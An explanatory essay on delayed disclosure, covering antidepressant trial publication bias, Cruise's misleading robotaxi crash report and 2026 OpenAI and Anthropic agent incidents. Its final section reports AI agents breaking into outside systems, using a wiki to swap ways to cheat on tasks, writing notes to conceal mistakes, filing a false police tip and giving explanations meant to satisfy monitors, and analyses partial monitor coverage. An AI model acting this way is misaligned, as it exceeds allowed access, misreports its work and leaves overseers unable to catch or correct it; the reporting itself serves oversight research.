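Of the 36 trials that were not positive, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared as successes and only three appeared as failures. The share of positive trials therefore rose in two steps:

- all trials in the FDA's files: 38 ÷ 74 = 51 per cent
- published trials, by the FDA's judgement: 37 ÷ 51 = 73 per cent
- published trials, by the articles' own account: 48 ÷ 51 = 94 per cent

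The first step comes from leaving some trials unpublished and the second from rewriting the results of others. Each seems to account for about half of the rise, but this depends on the order of the calculation. If rewriting is counted first, it raises the share only from 51 to 66 per cent (49 of 74 trials), and non-publication accounts for the remaining 28 points.

Some of the 23 missing trials probably appeared in some form, because the researchers excluded articles that covered several trials. Published and unpublished trials were similar in size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients, so size does not explain why trials went missing.

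### Hidden trials and switched outcomes

The number of successful trials doesn't measure how well a drug works, so Turner and colleagues used the effect size. This is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Source of the data | Effect size |
|---|---|
| FDA files, unpublished trials | 0.15 |
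| FDA files, all trials | 0.31 |
| FDA files, published trials | 0.37 |
| Journal articles | 0.41 |

The journals overstated the effect by 0.10, or 32 per cent. By this measure, somewhat more than half of the overstatement came from leaving out the unpublished trials, which raised the effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The remaining 0.04 arose because articles reported larger effects than the FDA had found in the same trials.

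If patients' results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug did better than about 62 per cent of patients on placebo, and an effect of 0.41 means about 66 per cent. The difference is modest for a single patient but matters more to anyone planning a new trial, because the number of patients needed varies with the inverse square of the effect. A researcher who relied on the journals' figure of 0.41 would recruit only 57 per cent of the patients required (0.31² ÷ 0.41²), and the trial would be more likely to fail.

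The 11 rewritten trials show how a failure can become a success without a false number. Each had missed its primary outcome, but the article presented some other, positive result as the main one. Nine articles left out the primary outcome altogether, and two reported it behind the better result. This is called outcome switching. Suppose that a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

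1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

An author who chooses the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success 40 per cent of the time with a drug that does nothing. Real measures of depression overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. An AI developer who publishes only a model's best test scores is also more likely to report a good result that is due to chance.

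Outcome switching can inflate a drug's results even if every trial appears in a journal. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a reanalysis of the same data, there were no unpublished trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) or of controlled-release paroxetine. Their effect sizes were still 10 and 11 per cent lower in the FDA's data than in the journals'. The largest differences, 39 and 41 per cent, were for mirtazapine and nefazodone.

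### How much depends on the FDA's verdict

The FDA's verdict on a trial is a judgement that depends on a threshold. A trial that just reaches statistical significance counts as positive, and one that just misses it does not, even if the two found nearly the same effect. The FDA had rated six of the 11 rewritten trials "questionable". Many of those six had significant results on several secondary outcomes, so their authors could argue that the FDA had been too strict. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the methods agreed on with the FDA are not necessarily better than others.

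Counting all 12 questionable trials as positive narrows the gap but does not close it. The true share of successes is then 50 of 74, or 68 per cent, against 94 per cent in the journals. Leaving the questionable trials out of both counts gives 61 per cent against 93 per cent. Effect sizes, which do not depend on how the trials are classified, were higher in the journals for all 12 drugs.

A trial of an effective drug can also end in a negative verdict. With 150 patients split evenly between drug and placebo, and a true effect size of 0.31, a trial has about an even chance of reaching statistical significance. The older trials were about that size, and about half of them succeeded. When the researchers pooled all the FDA's data, each drug still beat placebo. The companies could have published every trial and still shown that their drugs worked, though less well than the journals suggested.

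### Newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Half of the trials were positive, as in the earlier study, and all 15 of these were published in journals.

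Of the 15 negative trials of the newer drugs, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article with a positive conclusion. The share of negative trials published as negative was therefore 47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. (For the older drugs, the 2022 paper counts four of 37 negative trials as published that way, while the 2008 paper counts three of 36.) Of the 23 articles on the newer drugs, 16 were positive, or 70 per cent, although only 50 per cent of the trials were positive.

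The joint article on two trials of desvenlafaxine accounted for dropouts with a different method from the one planned. This gave a statistically significant combined result, which appeared in the abstract. The article mentioned only on the fifth page of the results that the trials had failed individually. Under the planned method, the combined effect was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

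The newer drugs' effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. This inflation of 0.05 is half the 0.10 for the older drugs, but because the newer drugs also had smaller effects, it fell less as a proportion, from 32 per cent to 21 per cent. The inflation disappears if the analysis includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved, but that is a lenient test, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials and companies publish those results most readily.

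The improvement also varied by drug. Journals reported all five negative trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the two drugs approved in 2013, as negative. All eight trials with missing or misleading publications tested desvenlafaxine or vilazodone. Vilazodone's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files, a larger proportional gap than for any of the 12 older drugs. With only four drugs, one company's decisions can greatly change the average.

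### What registration changed

Public registration is meant to give everyone a list of trials made before anyone knows the results, which the FDA already had. The US government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 an international group of medical editors announced that their journals would accept only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors to post results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the law requires registration within 21 days after the first patient enrols and results within 12 months after the trial's primary completion date.

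The newer antidepressant trials offer some evidence that registration helps get negative results published. Turner and colleagues list eight negative trials with a registry number. All eight reached a journal, though two did so only in the misleading joint article. Of the seven negative trials without a number, six were never published. But five of those six tested vilazodone, so the difference may reflect how one drug's sponsors behaved rather than the effect of registration.

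The researchers think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement, but accept that lawsuits, critical articles and public rankings of companies might have brought about much of it anyway. The results-posting requirement can hardly explain the honest articles about desvenlafaxine, because the FDA approved that drug in February 2008 and the registry only began accepting results that year. The editors' rule came early enough to have had an effect. A study by another group found that publication bias also fell after the 2007 law among trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. Like most before-and-after comparisons, it cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

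Registration alone does not stop outcome switching. The registry records what the researchers planned to measure, but an editor or reader has to compare the entry with the article to notice a change. Many journals that require registration still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

### Compliance with the reporting law

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 per cent of trials very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. An analysis cited in The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* found that as many as 59 per cent of covered trials had missed the deadline. The two figures are compatible because many sponsors post results late.

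According to an estimate in the same article, the law covers less than a quarter of all clinical trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists early safety trials (phase 1) and observational studies among the exemptions. Sponsors can also avoid the deadline by never marking a trial as finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research that found some sponsors deliberately left completed trials listed as "ongoing".

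Sponsors that break the law by not reporting trial results have faced little risk of a penalty. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*, the agency sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and only eight formal notices of noncompliance between 2021 and April 2026. The fine can reach $10,000 a day, but FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices shows no penalty against any of the eight recipients. Turner and colleagues noted that by 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent formal letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

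The few notices did have an effect. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that Ocugen submitted the results of a failed eye drug trial within 30 days of a notice in 2022. Acceleron, which received the first notice in 2021, also complied. It had already published its results in a paywalled journal in 2019, so a blank registry entry does not always mean that the sponsor hid the result.

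Europe has a similar problem. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a study that found half of all medicine trials in Europe were breaking a new transparency law. The agency announced countermeasures in July 2026, after 20 health groups complained.

The record is better for studies that the FDA requires or companies promise when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and that the great majority of the results became public. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found from official records that many such studies were behind schedule or overdue. Companies may well finish most of them eventually but leave doctors waiting years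 for the results.

Even with poor compliance, a registry provides a total to compare reported results against, which injury logs and body counts lacked. The FDA does not publicly track who has reported, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* uses the registry to list overdue trials and rank their sponsors. Nobody could have listed the 23 missing antidepressant trials this way without first obtaining the FDA's files.

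### Companies, authors and editors

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said when the agency announced its reminders that companies far too often suppressed unfavourable results. They have a motive, because a failed trial can hurt sales and the share price. But much of the failure to report is probably neglect. Some of the overdue trials had public funding, and two of the eight formal notices went to individual doctors. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites an earlier survey in which only 35 per cent of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

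Researchers without a commercial interest also prefer positive results. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, later one of Turner's co-authors, named this the "file drawer problem". *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, and the rest stay in file drawers. Editors may reject uninteresting results, and authors who expect a rejection may never write them up. For this reason, Turner and colleagues declined to say whether companies or journals were responsible for the 23 trials going unpublished.

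The editors' preferences are a weaker excuse for the 11 rewritten trials. An editor might have turned down an honest account of a failed trial, but the authors chose which outcome to put first. The company had named the primary outcome in its own protocol and reported the failure to the FDA, so it knew that the article's main result was not the one the trial was designed to test. The files don't show whether the authors meant to deceive or had persuaded themselves that the better-looking outcome was more meaningful.

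In a more serious case, SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its drug paroxetine did not help teenagers and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to The Good Men Project. The FDA later required its strongest warning on paroxetine and certain other antidepressants. Turner's two studies compared the journals with the FDA's files only on how well the drugs worked, not on side effects.

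Journals were publishing negative antidepressant trials by the time of the newer drugs, so it is harder to blame editors for the six that went unpublished. Antidepressants may also be an unusually bad case, since similar comparisons found less distortion for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs. Turner and colleagues suggest that companies have less need to report selectively when a drug works well enough for most of its trials to succeed.

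They favour Registered Reports, a system that removes the temptation for both authors and editors. A journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before anyone has collected data, so the result cannot influence that decision. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few of the major medical ones did.

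## Cruise and the crash report that left out the dragging

A company can mislead a safety regulator by leaving facts out, which is mainly how the rewritten antidepressant articles misled doctors. On 3 October 2023 Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), reported to the federal government that one of its cars had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise did not mention that the car had then driven on, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

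Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise published the resulting report and filed it with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024), so the public can compare what staff wrote to each other with what they told people outside the company.

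### The collision and the pullover

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman crossing Fifth Street against a red light stopped in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

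The Cruise car was at fault for what happened next. Its software wrongly registered a collision from the side, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map also kept it from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped again only because the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

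### What staff knew on 3 October

Cruise's regulators included the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permit to run cars without drivers. The times below come from Quinn Emanuel's report and Luu's notes on it.

| Time | Inside Cruise | What outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
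| 10.17 p.m. (2 October) | Contractors reach the scene; one photographs a trail of blood | – |
| 12.53 a.m. | Leaders have a 14-second video without the dragging | A press release blames the Nissan |
| 3.45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues online that the car drove on | – |
| 6.00 and 6.45 a.m. | Two crisis meetings discuss the dragging | Reporters still hear that the car stopped at once |
| 6.28 a.m. | Staff receive the full 45-second video | – |
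| 9.05 a.m. | A lawyer calls the car's movement the "biggest issue" | – |
| 10.30 a.m. | – | NHTSA's video freezes; nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11.30 a.m. | – | The DMV's video freezes; nobody mentions the dragging |
| 1.40 p.m. | – | NHTSA receives the full video |
| 2.37 p.m. | – | NHTSA receives a written report without the dragging |
| 3.30 p.m. | – | City officials see the full video and ask about the dragging |

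The full video had been available since 2.14 a.m., but the system notified staff only after it had processed all the car's other data. The engineer, Matt Wood, worked out the movement earlier from data the car had sent to Cruise's remote assistance centre. Seventy-seven employees were in the online channel when he posted his message, and 109 people attended one or both of the crisis meetings, besides staff in five conference rooms.

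Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before the regulators' meetings, but some evidently missed it. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, was on the attendance list for the six o'clock meeting, but said she still did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office later that morning. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he went into the DMV meeting unaware of it.

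The chief operating officer, Gil West, may have made the news sound less serious. In his message to six other senior leaders, as Luu reproduces it, he said the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths but did not mention the woman underneath. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place.

### A false line for reporters

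Shortly after midnight, before they knew about the dragging, Cruise's press staff had drafted a line saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Senior press staff knew about the dragging after the morning meetings, but the team kept giving reporters the same line well into the afternoon. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published versions of it. The car had stopped for an instant, but readers would have taken the line to mean that it stayed where it was.

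Early news coverage blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, so the company had good reason to correct it. But its leaders decided not to amend their own statement, partly because they thought an edit would damage their credibility. Aaron McLear, head of communications, argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician, and Cruise dropped the line a week later.

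### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise planned to show regulators the full video, say nothing about the dragging and wait for questions. Wood played the video from his home computer, and a poor internet connection made it freeze or go blank. At least two people in the NHTSA meeting remembered that he paused it after the first impact to answer questions and did not resume it.

The plan required viewers to notice the dragging, which appeared in one of nine camera views playing at once. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video said this part was easy to miss. But two Cruise employees who first saw the video at the afternoon meeting with city officials noticed at once that the car moved again, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The plan worked in that meeting because the connection did not fail.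 The officials also noticed the movement and had Wood replay the video several times.

The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting said Wood had played the full video, and a forensic check of his computer could not determine which version he played. If the full video froze before the dragging, both sides could have been honest.

Cruise staff knew that the regulators had missed the dragging. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer, wrote after the NHTSA meeting that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. After the DMV meeting, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, wrote in a message Luu quotes in full that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". One employee later recalled hearing a colleague who had been at the DMV meeting say they were lucky that nobody had asked.

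### How an omission became a false report

The written report to NHTSA was due within a day under the agency's standing general order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order called for a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the first draft. Fenrick had discussed the dragging that morning but approved the draft.

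Staff changed "launching the pedestrian in front of the AV" (autonomous vehicle) in the draft to "deflecting", and added that she had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane before the Nissan hit her. They kept the statement that the Cruise car had "braked aggressively" before contact. By Exponent's measurements, the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her, and most of the braking came afterwards.

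Some staff told Quinn Emanuel they had thought the form asked only about the collision itself. The words "post-crash details" make that reading hard to defend. The omission mattered legally because those words made the narrative incomplete under the order, even if a reader could find no outright lie in it.

The second report, due after ten days, repeated the narrative and added that there were "no updates". The same paralegal had asked colleagues for news about the crash and the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news. No lawyer checked the report before it went out.

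Cruise corrected the account in its third report, after GM pressed for a fuller one and Bleich took charge. Rubenstein had argued against including the dragging because a forthcoming recall notice would cover it. The delays below are measured from Wood's message at 3.45 a.m. on 3 October.

| Who learned from Cruise | How | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Full video | 10 hours |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Full video and answers | 12 hours |
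| DMV | Uploaded video | 10 days |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Video with written answers | 16 days |
| The public | Company blog post | 21 days |
| NHTSA | Corrected crash report | 31 days |

If the DMV did see the full video on 3 October, its lag would be about eight hours. Cruise also said it had offered to show the video to the utilities commission that day. The commission's analyst denied this under oath, but an internal Cruise message from 10 October, before the dispute began, supports Cruise's account.

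The DMV also received a written summary of the accident that left out the dragging. David Estrada, Cruise's head of government affairs, emailed it to the department's director at 8.28 a.m. on 3 October. He seems to have missed both crisis meetings, but he was in the online channel where Wood had posted his message. Cruise did not file the DMV's formal collision report because it read the rules as requiring the form only for cars with a testing permit, and the car in the accident was operating under a permit for commercial service.

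### Two findings on intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise employees meant to mislead regulators. The best support for this is that NHTSA received the full video 57 minutes before the written report. A company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would be unlikely to have sent the agency footage of it. Staff also discussed the dragging openly with city officials, who could have told the DMV, and the DMV did learn of it from another government agency.

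Quinn Emanuel also argued that relief after a meeting does not prove a plan to deceive beforehand. That is a reasonable point about the meetings, but the written report came later. By then Fenrick and Rubenstein both knew about the dragging and knew that regulators had not understood it. Wood's message predates the report by almost 11 hours, and nobody has found a dated document of this kind against the RAF.

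In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms, which include annual reports on a new safety compliance programme.

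Both the admission and the law firm's finding should be read with some caution. Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies under investigation, did not interview any regulators and was still reviewing documents when it reported. Cruise made its admission as part of a bargain, so no court tested the evidence, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. An intent to "influence" an investigation is also broader than an intent to deceive. The messages show at least that people who knew the truth let a misunderstanding stand when it helped the company, but not that they agreed to hide the dragging from every regulator.

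### What silence cost

NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 (Chapman, *NHTSA*, 2024), citing several incomplete reports, including the two that left out the dragging. The two federal penalties came to $2 million. Cruise maintained that its review had been reasonable and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. In January 2024, Cruise had offered California $75,000 to settle the utilities commission's complaint.

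Losing the right to operate probably cost far more. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, the day GM reported its quarterly earnings, as Fortune (2024) noted. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicle systems. By January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, and the company had announced it was cutting its workforce by 24 per cent.

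The omission caused only part of this. The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, and the first was that the cars might not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian. An honest briefing would not have fixed that problem, and Cruise might have lost its permits over the dragging anyway. Disclosing the dragging would also have contradicted the convenient story that another driver was wholly to blame. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices that morning to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco, so staff had an immediate reason to avoid the subject.

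But the omission gave the DMV its second ground and destroyed the goodwill Cruise needed to argue about the first. At a meeting on 16 October, state officials accused the company of misleading them, and one later said they felt "punked". Disclosing the dragging would have been risky, but it would have let Cruise discuss a software fault with officials who still trusted it. Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and West refused, saying the data did not justify it. Cruise grounded the fleet about three weeks later.

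### The reporting order after Cruise

NHTSA has since eased the order. The amended version took effect on 16 June 2025 as part of a policy meant to speed up the development of driverless vehicles. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the aim as streamlining the reports. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

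The Department of Transportation confirmed in a later filing that companies must still report crashes that meet the order's criteria. A shorter form doesn't have to weaken the rule if companies must still describe what happened after the impact. Without that requirement, Cruise's lawyers would have had a much better defence. Those who write reporting rules for developers of frontier AI models face the same choice of wording.

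Even complete reports are hard to turn into crash totals. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different details, so the counts in some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes.

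## OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents in 2026: when they were known and when they were disclosed

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later. It did not find the intrusion until August, so it could not have disclosed it for at least the first 44 of those days. Cruise staff, by contrast, knew about the dragging within hours, but the company took 31 days to give its federal regulator a correct crash report.

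Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has not noticed an incident from one that is keeping quiet about it unless they know both when the incident happened and when the company found out.

### The dates

Most of the incidents below happened while developers were training or testing their models. The dates come mainly from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. A dash marks a date that is unknown or does not apply.

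| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: six cases of misconduct | From October 2025 | One after six weeks | – | OpenAI, 16 September |
| OpenAI: German wiki | May to June | Weeks before 4 September | – | Reuters, 4 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
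| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | Before 30 July | By 30 July | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | Before 9 September | After 30 July | – | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | – | – | Anthropic, 9 October |
| Anthropic: model in a British government test | 25–28 July | By 4 August | – | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August; Anthropic, 23 October |

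These dates give the following delays in days. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

| Incident | From event to developer's knowledge | From knowledge to telling those affected | From event to first public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of OpenAI's six cases | – | – | 320–350 |
| German wiki | – | – | 96–126 |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 | 10–40 | 98 |
| Hugging Face breach | 9 | 1 | 5 |
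| False police tip | – | – | 83 |
| British government test | – | – | 7–10 |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach one day after learning of it, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, so staying silent would have been risky. When OpenAI found out about the Medicare portal and wiki incidents, nobody outside the company was known to be investigating them.

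Google and Meta had similar incidents. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Meta disclosed a break-in on 5 August. The contractor Irregular, which ran both companies' tests, told Associated Press that Meta's case involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One fault can therefore appear in several companies' disclosures, much as several reports of one crash inflate the totals for driverless cars.

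### Incidents the developers missed

OpenAI apparently did not know in mid-July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents.

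OpenAI already used monitors to check its models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons through a task, for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not the tests that led to the breach, where they might have given an earlier warning. OpenAI now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but after the breach its researchers made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the monitors should do well when tested on the same incident.

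These monitors may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested a newer model, Astra, and found that its chain of thought can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources in November on unreleased models at the two companies. Some of these models had reportedly given misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors. These claims are second-hand and hard to check. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

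The nine-day delay before OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach also depends on whose knowledge is counted. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The managers who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not know how serious this was. They repaired the affected system, unintentionally erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had set up a new board by 8 July. The delay was about eight weeks if counted from late May, when someone at OpenAI first saw the warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

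A monitor that checks only part of the work will miss some incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 agent incidents, report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed in September. Suppose that a monitor checks a random fifth of the samples and recognises every instance of misconduct in them. If a behaviour occurs *k* times, the chance of catching it at least once is

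1 − 0.8ᵏ

With 20 per cent coverage, the chance of detecting a behaviour at least once is 20 per cent if it occurs once, 67 per cent if it occurs five times and 89 per cent if it occurs ten times. A frequent behaviour should therefore be detected fairly soon, but a rare one could easily be missed.

In one of the two cases, copies of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol left themselves notes during long tasks that included instructions to conceal mistakes, and they often followed those instructions in later steps. The monitor detected this after six weeks. That seems slow for a common behaviour, so the monitor's partial coverage probably doesn't fully explain the delay. The monitor may have been poor at recognising the behaviour, or the behaviour may have been rare at first.

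A count is also hard to interpret when it covers only part of a run. In another case, OpenAI identified 27 notes in which an unreleased model had inserted improper instructions to itself. If OpenAI found those notes by checking a random fifth of the run, the whole run would have contained about 135.

Anthropic's first search for past incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A later review found a fourth, so the first search had found at most three-quarters of the break-ins. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the number of runs it searched, but four in 141,000 is not a fair estimate of the risk, because most of the runs probably gave the model no chance to break in. The break-ins happened in tests where a configuration error had left the internet connection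 open.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation within six weeks. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that supplies a model's tools. One reason was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased in favour of carrying on. The first explanation had given too much weight to the models' own accounts, and it reflected less badly on Anthropic's product.

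### Incidents OpenAI knew about

OpenAI did not tell the public about its agents' activity on a German wiki, although Reuters reported that company officials had learned of it weeks before the Reuters article appeared. Stan (2026), in *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, summarises the Reuters investigation. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board to swap ways to cheat on their tasks. Two outsiders found the edits in late August by searching the open web. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs a nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader.

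OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki as a research matter. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically handled misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions, as "largely a research question". It described such behaviour in research publications and the documents it issues with new models. The Hugging Face breach instead went to its security team, which had an established procedure for telling victims and the public.

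The Hugging Face breach was disclosed faster than the wiki activity because OpenAI had classed only the breach as a security incident. The breach was disclosed one day after OpenAI connected it to its agents. The wiki activity stayed private for weeks, and might have stayed private for much longer if Von Arx and Byrd had not gone looking.

Stan notes that, at about the same time, OpenAI did disclose Astra's occasional attempts to evade oversight. But a general statement about a model does not help the owner of a website that agents have been editing. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to avoid a second embarrassing story while it was dealing with Hugging Face, although the dates alone do not prove that this was why it kept quiet.

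OpenAI argued more convincingly that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but a disused wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the code's categories.

OpenAI's main defence in the Medicare case was the amount of data it had to search. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters on 15 October that the review after the Hugging Face incident covered 50 petabytes. AI systems flagged material for people to examine. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI expected the review to take months and was notifying dozens of third parties.

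The volume of logs is a good reason for OpenAI not finding the Medicare intrusion until August. It is a much weaker reason for then waiting between 10 and 40 days to report it, and it does not justify reporting it to a public mailbox. OpenAI may have spent some of that time confirming what the agent had done, but Lehane did not press the point and said that the company "should have been a lot faster and a lot quicker".

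The Australian government said the portal held aggregate data and that the agent had seen no personal information. The delay therefore seems to have done little direct harm, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that without asking the portal's operators.

Anthropic's police case also had minor consequences. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and wrote that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the message as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident after 83 days, but it is not known when its staff found the message, so the disclosure lag can't be calculated.

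### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July. On 29 July it said that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess its models' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published its own findings, and the outside team published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

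The outsiders had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but it invited them back after they questioned how it had selected the data, and again to give them a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

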